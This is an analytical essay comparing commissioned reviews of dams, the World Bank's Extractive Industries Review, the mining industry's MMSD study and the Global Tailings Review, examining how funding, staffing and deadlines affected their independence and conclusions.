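The forum held its last meeting in Cape Town a few months later and did not endorse the report unanimously. Some participants said that the guidelines were too rigid and would delay urgent projects, according to Water Power Magazine's *End of the road for WCD but UN establishes temporary unit*. A spokesman for the commission, who had an interest in a good outcome, said that views had softened and that all sides accepted the report as a solid reference point. A temporary unit at the UN Environment Programme took over publicising the report.

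The Bank had started the process but did not commit to all the guidelines. India and China, two of the world's largest dam builders, disregarded them. *Damming the World Bank*, a 2005 opinion piece in AlterNet, accused the Bank of abusing the commission it had helped create.

Critics of the process blame this on its design. Governments decide whether to build dams and the Bank decides whether to lend for them, but neither was involved enough in the commission to feel that its conclusions were theirs. Only one government ministry, a Chinese one, sent an official to Gland. Indian water officials complained that they should have had more say in choosing the members. When the commission later planned a visit to the Narmada valley, the Indian government saw this as interference, and relations almost broke down.

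Defenders reply that a commission run by governments and the Bank would have included no opponents of dams. Patrick McCully of the International Rivers Network wrote that the anti-dam movement took part only because governments had a weak role, since it was fighting their water and energy policies. Dubash and colleagues largely agreed. They thought stronger government involvement at the start would have left no room for campaigners, and that campaigners would have publicly attacked a commission with a Bank official on it.

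I find the defenders more convincing on credibility than on effect. China is the best test of the critics' case because it took part in the process. It sent an official to Gland, had a member on the commission and set up a group of experts to respond to the studies, but it still withdrew when the questions became more detailed. That suggests a seat doesn't give a government a sense of ownership if it dislikes where the review is going. But one seat among twelve is a small share, and China was building the Three Gorges dam at the time, so we can't tell from its withdrawal what a commission designed with governments would have achieved.

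Dubash and colleagues did not think the convenors had to choose so starkly between the two sides. They recommended that future commissions map all the interested groups at the outset and run linked selection processes within each. This might have prevented the fight over the first list and given industry an earlier reason to take part. It would probably have done less to improve relations with India, whose government objected both to its own small role and to a share of power for Patkar's movement.

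Dubash (2010), in *Reflections on the WCD as a Mechanism of Global Governance*, argued that commissions like the WCD are better at spreading norms than at making global rules. He thought that role was still critical, because he saw no other plausible way to debate the ideas behind such decisions that credibly included the poor and powerless. On that view, the guidelines were the part of the report most likely to fail, because the commission could not make any government or lender follow them. Peter Bosshard, who had co-written the campaigners' account of the Gland workshop, still defended the recommendations on the report's tenth anniversary in *The right course for rivers*.

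## The World Bank's Extractive Industries Review, 2001–2004

By 2000, the year the dams commission reported, the World Bank faced a similar campaign over oil, gas and mining, which development lenders call the extractive industries. Campaigners argued that in badly governed countries the revenue kept corrupt elites in power, while people near the wells and mines lost land and clean water. The Bank put only about $1 billion a year into these industries, according to *World Bank Board Disappoints NGOs* (Lobe, 2004), but its approval mattered more than its money. Many export credit agencies, the government bodies that finance and insure companies' work abroad, would join a project only if the Bank approved of it (Beattie, 2004, *World Bank has problem finding common cause with EIR*).

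At the Bank's annual meeting in Prague that year, its president, James Wolfensohn, told critics that he would examine the subject with them. *World Bank & Extractive Industries*, an article on the mining website 911Metallurgist, quotes him as hoping for a result that would "lead to an exclusion or to an inclusion on certain terms". The campaigners thought he was promising something like the dams commission. In July 2001 he appointed one man, Emil Salim of Indonesia, to lead an Extractive Industries Review.

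### One person instead of a commission

In its announcement, the International Finance Corporation (IFC, 2001), the arm of the Bank that lends to private companies, described a "consultative review" but did not explain why a single person would lead it. The evidence about the Bank's reasons is indirect. Steve Kretzmann of the Sustainable Energy and Economy Network, a campaign group in Washington, told Beattie that Bernard Salomé, the Bank official who helped run the review, had said the dams commission went wrong because nobody had brought the Bank into the process. Kretzmann concluded that the Bank disliked the commission's report and did not intend to let the same thing happen again.

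Kretzmann was an opponent reporting someone else's remark, but Wolfensohn wrote something similar himself. According to Down to Earth, a group that campaigns on Indonesia's environment, he insisted in January 2002 that Bank staff take an active part in the consultations. Without their involvement, he wrote, the recommendations would probably not be based on the facts of the Bank's operations and would be of little use to its board. The Bank had no seat on the dams commission. Appointing a single reviewer also spared the Bank a negotiation over members like the one that had given campaigners a say in choosing that commission.

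Salim was a plausible choice on paper. He had been Indonesia's minister for population and environment for almost 15 years, had co-chaired a world commission on forests, and was chairing the preparations for the United Nations' 2002 summit on sustainable development. In the preface to the review's final report, *Striking a Better Balance* (2003), he recalled that a former mining director of the Bank had phoned him in June 2001. When Salim objected that he was no expert on mining, the caller replied that the job needed experience of the environment and sustainable development.

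Campaigners were suspicious of him because he had served under President Suharto, Indonesia's former dictator. They were at least as worried that he was the only reviewer. Anyone who controlled what he read or drafted his text could shape the whole report, whereas a commission member influenced by the Bank would still need the other members' agreement. Campaigners told Beattie that the review was a sham that the Bank would secretly steer.

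The formal protest focused on the Bank's control of the review and did not criticise Salim. In October 2001, 28 organisations signed the Halifax Initiative's *Letter to James Wolfensohn* (2001), which asked that Salim be free to choose his experts, his work plan and the location of his office. They objected that the terms of reference stated the Bank's belief that extractive industries could help reduce poverty, which was the question under review. They also asked the Bank to stop financing new extractive projects until the review ended and to promise to carry out the review's recommendations as far as it could. They wrote that they would probably withdraw if the Bank did not meet these requests.

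### The budget

Salim initially had little control over the review's budget. Down to Earth reported in January 2002 that the Bank and two trust funds, one Norwegian and one German, were providing $3 million. Its next factsheet put the total at $3.1 million and reported that half was already set aside for the secretariat in Washington and for Bank staff to attend meetings. The secretariat could not release money at Salim's request, and his team had to negotiate its budgets with the Bank's oil, gas and mining departments, whose work he was reviewing.

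On 2 January 2002, six months into the job, Salim wrote to Wolfensohn that he lacked the time, the independence and the trust that the review needed. The Bretton Woods Project's *NGOs continue challenge to Bank on oil, gas and mining* (2002) reports that the Bank then moved the deadline from October 2002 to June 2003 and the secretariat's base to Jakarta, where Salim lived. Wolfensohn refused more money, saying the board was "adamant" about it, so the same sum had to last another eight months.

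Salim gained control of the money the Bank had not already spent or earmarked, and the right to raise funds elsewhere as long as this did not endanger his independence. He had to bargain for these terms after the Bank had hired the staff and committed half the budget, whereas Morse and Berger had settled comparable terms before they started work on Sardar Sarovar. The campaigners' threat to withdraw probably helped him, because a consultation without the Bank's critics would have had little credibility.

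911Metallurgist instead reports, without a citation, that Salim had $4.8 million and "full budget authority". Salim's preface to the final report describes his appointment and his advisers but mentions no sum. The two amounts could both be right if the Bank added money later, since the review ran about six months beyond even the extended deadline. The higher figure could also be a copying error, as the same article puts the IFC's commitments for 2004 at $4.8 billion. The claim of full authority is wrong for the first six months, and after that Salim controlled only the part of the budget that others had not already allocated. The better-supported figure is about $3 million, which comes from factsheets that drew on the Salim–Wolfensohn letters and the review's own website.

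### The secretariat

Senior Bank officials also chose Salim's staff, including Salomé, who was on loan from the Bank. In January 2002 a secretariat of four worked in the IFC's offices in Washington, while Salim worked in Jakarta with a personal assistant and a half-time secretary. Down to Earth called Salomé the deputy head of the secretariat, though Salim later called him its head. According to the factsheet, Salomé had communicated with outside groups without coordinating with the rest of the team, and this had damaged their trust.

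The move to Jakarta in February 2002 changed less than it seemed to, because Salomé moved too and kept his post, and three of the original staff stayed in Washington. Salim did add two people of his own choosing, Chandra Kirana as his executive assistant and Robert Goodland, a retired environmental specialist from the Bank, as an adviser.

Salim's secretariat wrote the summaries of what participants said at the regional workshops, according to the opening pages of the Extractive Industries Review's *Regional Consultation Workshop for Africa* (2003). One activist recalled Salomé saying, "My strategy is to bury you in paper." Beattie also reported that Salomé had made clear he would prevent campaigners from dominating the review. These accounts all come from his opponents. Even if they are accurate, a secretariat has a legitimate reason to stop one group from dominating a consultation. The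 problem was that Salomé, who was deciding how much influence was too much, was on loan from the Bank.

Early in 2003 the secretariat posted a working paper, "Compilation of Consultation Inputs". Mines and Communities' *Extractive Industries is not the Answer for Decent and Sustainable Livelihood* (2003), a statement by six Indonesian and Australian groups, criticised the paper for concluding that the Bank should stay in oil, gas and mining and that such projects could reduce poverty. The groups objected that it left out the opposing case campaigners had made at every consultation, and that two regional workshops, a workshop for indigenous peoples and the commissioned research were still to come. They also complained that the secretariat had discussed the paper with Bank staff and industry before showing it to them, and had heard that even Salim might not have seen it first.

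Beattie describes a leaked early draft of the report, sympathetic to the oil and mining industry, that was probably the same document. The leak forced quick changes, and Salomé left. Goodland told Beattie that Salomé had to resign once it became clear that he was giving the Bank's contributions an unfair advantage. Goodland was an insider and could have known, but he also advised Salim and supported the final report. Salomé did not return Beattie's calls or emails, so his version is missing. In the final report, Salim thanks Salomé first among the staff and gives no reason for his departure. Kirana took over the secretariat and became closely involved in writing the report.

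Salomé's departure did not win back the Indonesian campaigners. Local groups walked out of the Asia-Pacific workshop, held in Bali in late April 2003, and Salim recorded their complaint that the review was "just a disguised [World Bank Group] public relations stunt". They had several grievances besides the working paper, including the Bank's "undemocratic" choice of an eminent person over a commission. Most organisations in Indonesia, the country Salim knew best, had refused to take part from the start, according to Down to Earth's *The Extractive Industries Review* (2004).

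The timing only partly supports the idea that Salomé, the Bank's man, had tilted the text towards industry and that his removal tilted it back. In August 2003, months after he had gone, Salim himself circulated a letter claiming that contributors wanted the Bank to promote extractive industries actively as a way to reduce poverty. The Bretton Woods Project's *Controversial extractives review nears endgame* reports that the letter angered campaigners. Yet the draft report of that period already proposed that the Bank phase out coal and oil. The change of secretariat may have mattered a great deal, but it was one of several changes that year. Salim also received the commissioned research and his advisers' views between the early working paper and the final text.

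### A secretariat run by the critics

Campaigners could also tilt a review. In the same years the Bank took part in a four-year consultation on structural adjustment, the privatisation, open trade and other market reforms that it promoted in poor countries. The Structural Adjustment Participatory Review International Network (SAPRIN) carried out the consultation through campaign groups and local academics. Brothers Doug and Steve Hellinger led its secretariat. They came from the Development Gap, a Washington organisation whose declared mission was to tell Americans about the "ecological and economic devastation" that such reforms were causing.

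SAPRIN reported in 2002 that structural adjustment had increased poverty and inequality. Beattie was not surprised by this result, or that the Bank did not change course. His brief account does not say how the Hellingers handled the evidence, and they may have been right about adjustment. But a reader who could predict the verdict from the staff list would learn as little from it as from a report drafted by Salomé clearing the oil industry. The Hellingers' views were at least public, so readers could allow for them, whereas a secretariat on loan from the Bank worked under the name of an independent reviewer.

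### What Salim recommended

Salim's final report reached the Bank in mid-January 2004. He concluded that the Bank still had a role in extractive industries, but only if governments and companies managed the revenue for the benefit of the poor, social and environmental policies became much more effective, and everyone involved respected human rights. He recommended that the Bank assess how well a country was governed before supporting a project there, and that it keep out of areas of armed conflict and important natural habitats.

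He wanted companies to obtain the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and other communities affected by a project. Free means without coercion, and prior means before the project begins. Down to Earth stressed that this rule would let communities refuse a project, which goes further than a right to be consulted.

The review's most contested advice was on energy. It recommended that the Bank phase out its investments in oil production by 2008 and increase its investment in renewable energy by about 20% a year. Campaigners celebrated a call for an immediate end to coal finance, but the passage that 911Metallurgist reproduces is milder. There, the review noted that the Bank had not invested in new coal mines for some years and recommended that this continue. Fossil fuels made up 94% of the Bank's energy portfolio and renewables 6%, according to the Bretton Woods Project's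 *Extractives report tables harsh criticism, many suggestions*.

*World Bank must reform on extractive industries* (Salim, 2004), a newspaper article defending the report, relies mainly on a pattern across countries. Those that depend on oil, gas and mining tend to have more poverty, child deaths, corruption and civil war than countries with more varied economies. Salim's team found benefits for the poor only after a country had developed democratic government. He concluded that the Bank should spend its money on governance first, and that large oil companies, most of them richer than the countries they worked in, did not need the Bank's help with their risks.

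The International Council on Mining and Metals, an association of large mining companies, replied that the correlations behind this "resource curse" were statistically weak and that the review had ignored the finding that 73% of projects earned satisfactory economic returns. The first objection has some force, since a correlation between oil and bad government does not show which causes the other. The second addresses a different question, because a mine can earn a good return while its neighbours get poorer if the profit goes to shareholders and ministers.

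The Bank's own evaluators had meanwhile come close to Salim's view on governance. In an internal draft of January 2003, which the groups in Bali quoted at length, they saw little argument for expanding extractive industries in countries that could not control corruption or manage the revenue. The 2008 deadline for oil was based on climate change instead, and also applied to well-governed countries.

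### Lobbying, the remit and disinterested parties

Because the decision was Salim's alone, he was the obvious target for everyone with an interest in it. Goodland, who defended Salim, admitted that Salim's position swung back and forth, apparently depending on who had lobbied him last. A new draft would suddenly contain something very positive about nuclear power, and Goodland could tell who Salim had just been talking to. In September 2003 the Sustainable Energy and Economy Network's *Counter industry influence on World Bank* (2003) accused industry of flooding the secretariat with fake requests from "communities" for more coal and oil projects. It then gave the network's supporters Salim's email address and urged them to write to him. A few days after publishing Salim's article, the Financial Times called the eminent-person model flawed because it set off battles to influence that person.

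Industry also complained about balance. Mark Moody-Stuart, chairman of the mining company Anglo American, sat on Salim's advisory group, which the review appointed in 2003. He wrote to Salim that December that the group was unbalanced, that nobody had been open about how its members were selected, and that developing countries with large extractive industries had too little representation. The commissioned research gives this complaint some support. Bankwatch's *Extractive Industries Review Reports* (2005) lists six research reports, three of them by environmental or indigenous-rights organisations and none by an industry body. Fergus MacKay, who co-wrote the report on indigenous peoples, was also one of Salim's advisers. Geoff Nettleton, another co-author, publicly criticised Salim's draft for departing from the evidence submitted to the review, including his own.

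Several officials and executives thought Salim had gone beyond his brief. Early drafts attacked the Bank's structural adjustment programmes in general. Sharon White of Britain's development ministry objected to a passage calling for the Bank to perform acts of contrition for centuries of European colonialism. Moody-Stuart argued that a review should involve many interests but address a narrow question, and that this one had strayed into climate change and structural adjustment. He also thought that "giving extreme advice which will be rejected is not doing your job".

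The charge that the review exceeded its terms of reference is more convincing for colonialism than for climate change. The terms asked what the Bank's future role in extractive industries should be if it was to promote sustainable development, and it would have been odd to discuss sustainable oil production without mentioning carbon emissions. But they also asked Salim to identify areas of agreement and set out the alternatives where people disagreed. Salim thought his job was to reach a verdict, while the Bank thought it was to report stakeholders' views, and the IFC (2004) still described the finished document that way.

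Salim defended working alone in an email to Beattie. He wrote that one reviewer could follow his conviction and conscience "without feeling the necessity to compromise with others", whereas members of a commission normally had to sacrifice some of their principles. The dams commission supports his point, since its members had to agree on a text. Salim could recommend that the Bank leave oil within five years, which no commission with an oil executive on it would have signed. But for the same reason, he had no oil executive's signature to show the board when the industry rejected the report. Working alone also did little to protect him from lobbyists, whereas a commissioner who changed position after every meeting would have had to explain the changes to the other members.

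Herman Daly, a former World Bank economist who joined the advisory group late, thought the consultation had a deeper fault. He told Beattie that stakeholders are by definition interested parties and that a review also needs people without a stake: "If there are no disinterested parties, you can forget the whole thing." The plan for the regional workshops left little room for such people. Of the 70 participants at each workshop, 25 were to represent civil society, 15 governments, 15 industry and 10 the Bank, which left five places for everyone else, including academics.

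Daly's point also applies to the dams commission, which tried to balance interests rather than find people without any. Disinterested members are hard to find, since people who know enough about oil finance to judge it have usually worked in it or campaigned against it, and Daly himself had worked for the Bank. Still, such members would have helped with the factual question of whether these projects make poor people better off, which neither lobbying nor balance could settle. As late as September 2003, Salim's own advisory group complained that his draft had failed to address this question.

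### Projects approved while the review ran

The Bank never adopted the moratorium that campaigners had asked for in 2001. It continued to finance extractive projects and advise governments on mining laws, including in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Georgia and Chad. In November 2003 the IFC's board approved a loan of up to $125 million for the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan pipeline, which would carry oil from Azerbaijan to Turkey's Mediterranean coast. The review's draft report, which recommended an end to oil finance, had been circulating since at least September, and Bank managers were already arguing against parts of it. Salim dated his preface 24 November and opened the executive summary with the pipeline loan.

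By approving one of the world's longest oil pipelines a few weeks before the report was due, the board made it hard to believe that the central question was still open. A pause would have had drawbacks, though, because the review took more than two years, far longer than planned, and governments that wanted a pipeline or mine had not asked for the review.

The Bank promised a response within 90 days of receiving the report. By February 2004 the Financial Times had a leaked draft in which management rejected much of it, according to Mines and Communities' *Letter of protest on World Bank chiefs reject proposal to quit oil* (2004). Nobel laureates wrote to Wolfensohn that month urging him to accept all the recommendations. In the Halifax Initiative's *300 Civil Society Organizations Call on Bank to implement EIR* (2004), many of the campaigners who had distrusted Salim thanked him and also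 asked the Bank to act on the recommendations. Some of this support probably reflected agreement with his conclusions rather than faith in the process. Twenty large commercial banks, including Barclays, wrote in opposition. Among governments, Britain's development secretary, Hilary Benn, opposed a blanket withdrawal from oil, while Indonesia's finance minister asked the Bank to make every effort to implement the report.

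Salim kept campaigning for his report, unlike Morse and Berger, who could only protest by letter. He met Wolfensohn in January and April, toured Europe at the invitation of governments and campaigners, and published his newspaper article in June, while the Bank's directors were discussing its response. This kept the report in public view but gave him no say in the decision. Down to Earth had pointed out in early 2002 that the Bank would not say what it would do with his recommendations, and the changes Salim obtained in January 2002 did not alter this.

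Management published its response on 17 June 2004 and the executive directors endorsed it on 3 August, asking for refinements to the parts on poverty reduction and local participation. The Bank would continue to invest in oil, gas and coal on a "selective" basis. Wolfensohn's reason was that 1.6 billion people still had no electricity and 2.3 billion depended on harmful fuels such as wood and dung. He promised to review progress yearly, give more attention to governance and openness about revenue, and increase loans for renewable energy and energy efficiency by about 20% a year over five years.

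The Bank could therefore say that it agreed with most of the recommendations, and by number this may have been true. Salim himself had proposed the 20% growth rate for renewables, but he had paired it with withdrawal from oil. Without that withdrawal, it would change the Bank's portfolio only slowly. If renewables started at 6% of the energy portfolio and grew 20% a year for five years while fossil fuel investment stayed level, they would reach about 14%.

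Moody-Stuart's explanation, that the advice was too extreme for the Bank to adopt, is probably partly right, since many of the governments on the Bank's board relied on oil or sold oil equipment. The campaigners made compromise harder by treating adoption of the whole report as a test of the Bank's sincerity. But the pipeline vote and the leaked response suggest that management had made up its mind about oil before it formally considered the report. If Salim had been more moderate, the Bank might have accepted more of his advice, though perhaps mostly advice it was ready to follow anyway. One of the review's consultants, speaking anonymously to Lobe, was less struck by the rejection than by the Bank's lack of research. He said that despite all the talk about whether these industries reduce poverty, the Bank had done almost nothing rigorous to find out until very recently.

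## Two reviews convened by the mining industry, 2000–2002 and 2019–2020

While the World Bank was still deciding how to run Salim's review, the largest mining companies were paying for a study of their industry, the Mining, Minerals and Sustainable Development project (MMSD). The idea came from a lunch that Robert Wilson, the chairman of Rio Tinto, hosted in London in late 1998 for the heads of other mining companies. Metal prices were low, several dams holding mine waste had failed, and local residents were blocking proposed mines. In January 1999, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, nine chief executives agreed on a study of the industry's problems, a conference to discuss the results, and a new trade association, which became the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM).

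*Architecture for Change* (Danielson, 2006) describes in detail how the study worked. Luke Danielson directed the study, and ICMM helped to fund the publication, so his favourable judgements deserve somewhat less weight. His account of the study's difficulties is more reliable, because he had little reason to invent them.

### Who ran the study

The companies hired the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a London research institute, first to design the study and then to carry it out. IIED had helped develop the idea of sustainable development but had no record on mining, so it had no past campaigns to defend. It also agreed not to keep any mining expertise after the project, so the mining research centres whose help it needed did not have to fear a new competitor for grants.

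The people involved were closer to the industry than the institute was. Richard Sandbrook, IIED's executive director, advised Rio Tinto on the structure of the initiative before the Davos meeting and then led the team that designed the study. He left IIED to become the project's coordinator, working for the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association in Geneva. Sandbrook and IIED's new director interviewed the candidates for project director with two representatives of the mining companies, and Danielson got the job.

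Critics thought the companies had chosen a partner they already knew. Nostromo Research's *SD Unsustained* (2002), a critique written for the Society of St Columban, a Catholic missionary society, pointed out that Sandbrook and his colleagues had helped Rio Tinto organise forums with its critics in the late 1990s. Almost every well-informed critic of the company had boycotted the forums. This history helps explain why some campaigners distrusted the project before it had published anything, though it does not show that IIED would slant a study.

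### The money

The companies funded IIED through the World Business Council, which received their pledges, handled the money and contracted with the institute. Danielson calls this a small preliminary step towards distancing the project from its sponsors. The researchers did not have to negotiate with individual companies, although the council was itself a business body.

In its project design, IIED estimated the cost at about $5 million and recommended that companies provide 60% and others 40%. Danielson admits that there was nothing special about this ratio. The designers chose it because they thought they could achieve it and that it would let them defend the project as more than an industry exercise. The companies pledged their share, $3 million, before work began.

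The budget then grew. The detailed plan included regional studies in Australia, southern Africa and the Americas and cost more than $9 million, and the project eventually spent over $10 million in cash. To keep to the ratio, it would have had to raise $4 million outside the industry instead of $2 million. IIED's *Breaking New Ground*, the final report published in 2002, concedes that the project missed the target in cash, although many non-commercial sponsors contributed staff time and other help. The World Bank was a sponsor but gave no money. Danielson's team heard that any cash the Bank might have given them had gone to Salim's review.

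The number of mining companies and related firms sponsoring the project rose from nine to 29. The other sponsors included several governments, the UN Environment Programme, two conservation organisations and an international trade union federation. Having more sponsors made it harder for any single company to threaten the project by withdrawing. It did less to protect the study from the industry as a whole, because the companies had similar interests in how the report described mining. By comparison, industry had supplied only about 10% of the money for the World Commission on Dams.

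The sponsors stated in IIED's *Breaking New Ground* that they had no authority over the contents and that paying had given them no special access. IIED also kept the right to publish the report independently. These terms protected the text, but the original terms let the sponsors agree the project's plans, budgets and timetables, and the timetable proved very important.

### What the Assurance Group could do

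The project's designers created the Assurance Group, a board of outsiders, to protect the project's independence. It had 25 members, including Charles Secrett of Friends of the Earth, a banker from Barclays, trade unionists and academics. Sandbrook and Danielson chose the first 15 after consulting interested organisations, some of which lobbied hard. United Nations bodies were among the most energetic lobbyists, mainly trying to keep out candidates from other United Nations bodies. The group's nominations committee then looked for gaps in the membership and found the remaining members.

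Danielson defends this way of starting. Waiting for every interested group to choose its own representatives would have left the project without oversight for months, and small-scale miners and many indigenous communities had no worldwide organisation that could choose for them. The drawback was that two men picked most of the members of the group that would oversee their work.

The Assurance Group could comment on the plans, research and drafts, and its members could attach dissenting views to the report, but the group had no veto. If the group as a whole disagreed with the researchers, the terms required only that someone inform the sponsors. This was an odd remedy because the group's job included keeping the sponsors at a distance.

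Several campaign groups objected to this halfway status. They said they could accept either a board of directors with legal authority or a purely advisory committee. They also wanted the project to publish no report without consensus, while the companies insisted on a report either way. The committee that negotiated the project's charters settled everything except the group's status, and some organisations stayed away because of it.

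Danielson thought the arrangement worked because a report without the group's support would have carried little weight. His best evidence is from December 2001, when the group decided that the draft was not ready for public comment and the researchers went back to work on it. The group used real influence there, at a time when delay was a serious problem. But he also writes that the members were worried about the quality of the draft, not its main conclusions, so the episode does not show whether the group could have made the researchers add a conclusion that the mining companies disliked.

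In their final statement, the group's members said they believed that the researchers had kept their independence, consulted widely and worked openly. The members had not tried to agree on the conclusions. Secrett's name on the MMSD statement therefore showed only that he thought the researchers had behaved properly, and readers could learn less from it than from the opponents' signatures on the dams report.

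The group also had ties to the companies. One member, Doug Yearley, had helped to launch the initiative as chief executive of Phelps Dodge. The group's first chair, Jay Hair, had led the largest environmental organisation in the United States, but he left partway through to become the first secretary-general of ICMM. Danielson reports that some people grumbled privately about giving the post to a career environmentalist, so the appointment was not an obvious favour to the companies. Still, the person whose job was to guarantee the project's independence from the mining industry had taken a job with the industry's new association. The Morse panel's terms would have prevented such a move, because they barred members from later working for the Bank.

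### The deadline

The chief executives wanted results in time for the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg in September 2002, and planned to present the report at their own conference in Toronto that May. They chose the summit as the end point before any other interested group was involved.

In April 2000 the project had two employees, borrowed computers and no office of its own. IIED's usual hiring procedure took nearly six months. The team planned to discuss an early draft with the Assurance Group in London on 13 September 2001, but the 11 September attacks stopped flights, and the meeting moved to December. After the group asked for more work, IIED released a draft of more than 500 pages on 4 March 2002 and took comments until 17 April. That left about two weeks to revise it before Toronto. Nostromo Research's client, the Society of St Columban, called this an impossible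 task if the team meant to take criticism seriously.

Danielson replies that staff logged the comments and discussed the serious ones before deciding what to do. He agrees that the time was too short, and advises anyone organising a similar process not to schedule a closing event for its results. The short schedule left the report unpolished and had other effects. The team never found an organisation that could represent China's coal miners, probably the largest mining workforce in the world. Staff contracts ended in mid-May 2002, before the report came back from the printer, and the team abandoned a survey of what researchers should study next.

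He also thinks there would have been no project without the summit, because its deadline persuaded the companies to fund it. Many of them would not have committed millions of dollars to a discussion that might end without a report. The deadline gave the sponsors some certainty without their having to change the text. It also limited whom the researchers could reach and how much they could revise, which affects a report's conclusions.

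### Why campaigners refused

Late in 2000 several campaign groups decided to boycott the project and began to press others to do the same. York University in Canada withdrew a conference invitation to one of the project's researchers after a campaign group complained. At one workshop an activist took part in the discussion but turned her chair to face the back of the room whenever a member of the project's staff spoke.

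Danielson distinguishes campaigners who rejected any contact with mining companies from a larger number who were wary of this particular project. Some of the wary campaigners attended "in their individual capacities", so that their organisations could later accept or reject the result. The companies had been planning for at least a year before most campaigners heard of the project. By then a new campaigners' network, the Global Mining Campaign, had received money from the Ford Foundation. Its members decided at an early meeting not to take part formally in the project.

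Nostromo Research, setting out the opponents' objections, called the project "pre-scripted by the industry itself" and complained that the money came overwhelmingly from companies, which also set the timetable. It thought the study should have examined whether mining can be compatible with sustainable development at all, instead of assuming that it can. It also accused the project of ignoring indigenous communities until near the end. Danielson disputes this last charge. He says that his team invited an indigenous representative to the first workshop in May 2000, but that visa problems kept her away and she later stopped returning calls. The invitation counts against the claim that the project ignored these communities from the start, though it does not settle whether the project consulted them well.

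The critics' suspicion of the companies' motives had some support from within the industry. An Australian mining executive said publicly that the project's purpose was "to hose down the NGOs". But Philip Crowson, Rio Tinto's former chief economist, attacked the draft for giving campaigners and local communities too much weight compared with governments. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that a study is right, and Crowson no longer worked for a sponsor.

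Campaign leaders later told Danielson that the promise to close the project down after the summit caused the most trouble. Joining would have meant arguing with their allies, and the companies were offering a conversation that would stop within two years. IIED was chosen partly because it had no long-term stake in mining, but this also gave campaigners a reason to stay away. The project's leaders told the companies several times that a commitment to continue talking might bring more groups in. The companies made no such commitment while the project lasted, perhaps because the leading firms could not persuade the rest.

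Many of the wary groups did attend the Toronto conference, after private negotiations with the industry. Danielson interprets their attendance partly as approval of the report. The groups may also have found it easier to debate a finished report with the companies than to lend their names to writing it.

### What the companies did with the report

The sponsors had stated that the project's conclusions did not bind them. ICMM took up some of the recommendations and adopted principles of its own. The governments of Canada and South Africa, which had been involved in the project, proposed a forum of mining countries that later had more than 30 members. Campaigners drew on the research when they wrote standards for responsible mining. The report also proposed a permanent forum open to all sides and controlled by none, but this had not been created by the time Danielson wrote, and IIED had no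 staff left who could press for it.

Ten years after the report, Abbi Buxton of IIED reviewed progress. According to the summary in Eco-Business' *Mining, Minerals and Sustainable Development*, she found that the sector had better standards on paper but still needed to carry them out.

### After Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a tailings dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. Tailings are the finely ground, often wet waste left after extracting metal from ore. The mine's owner, Vale, was a member of ICMM. A safety standard written by ICMM alone would have had little credibility after the collapse, so ICMM convened the Global Tailings Review with the UN Environment Programme and the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed network of large investors.

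Mining companies again supplied money, this time through ICMM. The conveners appointed Bruno Oberle, a former head of Switzerland's environment agency, as chair. His small panel included engineers and social scientists, and it consulted the public on a draft at the end of 2019.

The main difference from MMSD was that all three conveners had to endorse the tailings standard, whereas IIED could publish whatever it liked. This gave the two outside bodies real power to reject a standard they thought too weak, but it also let the mining companies reject one they thought too strict. ICMM's council consists of its members' chief executives, so the people in charge of the dams could in effect refuse the rules governing those dams.

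At least one important requirement became more flexible between the draft and the final standard, which the conveners published on 5 August 2020. The draft would have required companies to design every new tailings facility as if its failure would have extreme consequences, unless they met several conditions for a lower rating. The final version lets a company design for the consequences it currently expects, as long as it shows that it could later upgrade the facility to the strictest criteria. This has an engineering rationale, since a dam in an empty desert does not threaten a town. But people may later settle near the dam, and strengthening it then would be harder than building it to the strictest criteria at the start.

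The standard's 77 requirements cover matters such as design, monitoring, emergency plans and public disclosure. It does not ban upstream dams, in which the builder raises the wall on top of deposited waste. The dam that failed at Brumadinho was of this type, and Brazil banned such dams after the disaster. Where a new facility may affect the rights of indigenous peoples, the company has to "work to obtain" their consent, which is weaker than a rule against building without it.

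Campaign groups including Earthworks and MiningWatch Canada published stricter guidelines in 2020. They wanted communities to have the right to refuse a dam and opposed building new ones directly above people's homes. They also objected to the process, because people who live below tailings dams could comment on the draft but had no convener of their own and so could not withhold endorsement. Investors had some reason to be strict, since they lose money when a dam fails, but their lives are not at risk. Two members of the expert panel, Andrew Hopkins and Deanna Kemp, later wrote a book criticizing the industry's influence on the standard.

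The conveners reply that companies are more likely to follow rules they helped write. This argument has some merit. ICMM committed all its members to meeting the standard by August 2023 at the facilities where a failure would do the most harm, and by August 2025 at the rest. MMSD's sponsors had accepted no such obligation, and the World Bank had rejected Salim's central recommendation on oil. If the panel had banned upstream dams outright, ICMM might have withheld its endorsement, and the panel had no other way to bind the companies.

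How much the companies gave in return depends on whether they comply. At both deadlines, members published assessments of their facilities, and some, to their credit, reported that sites still did not fully meet the standard. A company that intended to ignore the rules would probably not have agreed to publish its failures. Still, companies played a large part in assessing themselves. The conveners launched a separate institute to oversee independent auditing only in 2025, after the first deadline had passed. The commitment also does not cover the many mining companies outside ICMM.

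Investors can also influence those companies. In 2019 an investor group led by the Church of England's pension fund asked several hundred mining companies, many of them outside ICMM, to disclose details of their tailings dams. Many answered, although they had not helped to write the request. This suggests that a review can get some cooperation from an industry without giving it a veto. It doesn't prove that investors could have imposed a stricter standard, because publishing a list of dams costs far less than rebuilding one.

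## The Gujarat experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

The mining companies that adopted the tailings standard played a large part in assessing their own dams. The obvious remedy is to require companies to hire outside auditors, as the Indian state of Gujarat has done for heavily polluting factories since 1996. These audits were compulsory, so they were not strictly commissioned reviews, but each factory chose and paid its auditor, as a company commissioning a review would.

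At the World Bank and in the mining industry, the reviewers, the funding and the political pressure all varied together, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat that changed the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers could also measure the pollution themselves and compare it with the auditors' reports.

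### The ordinary system

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for the trial. The Gujarat High Court then ordered yearly audits. An auditor spent about a day at each plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and its boiler's chimney stack, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

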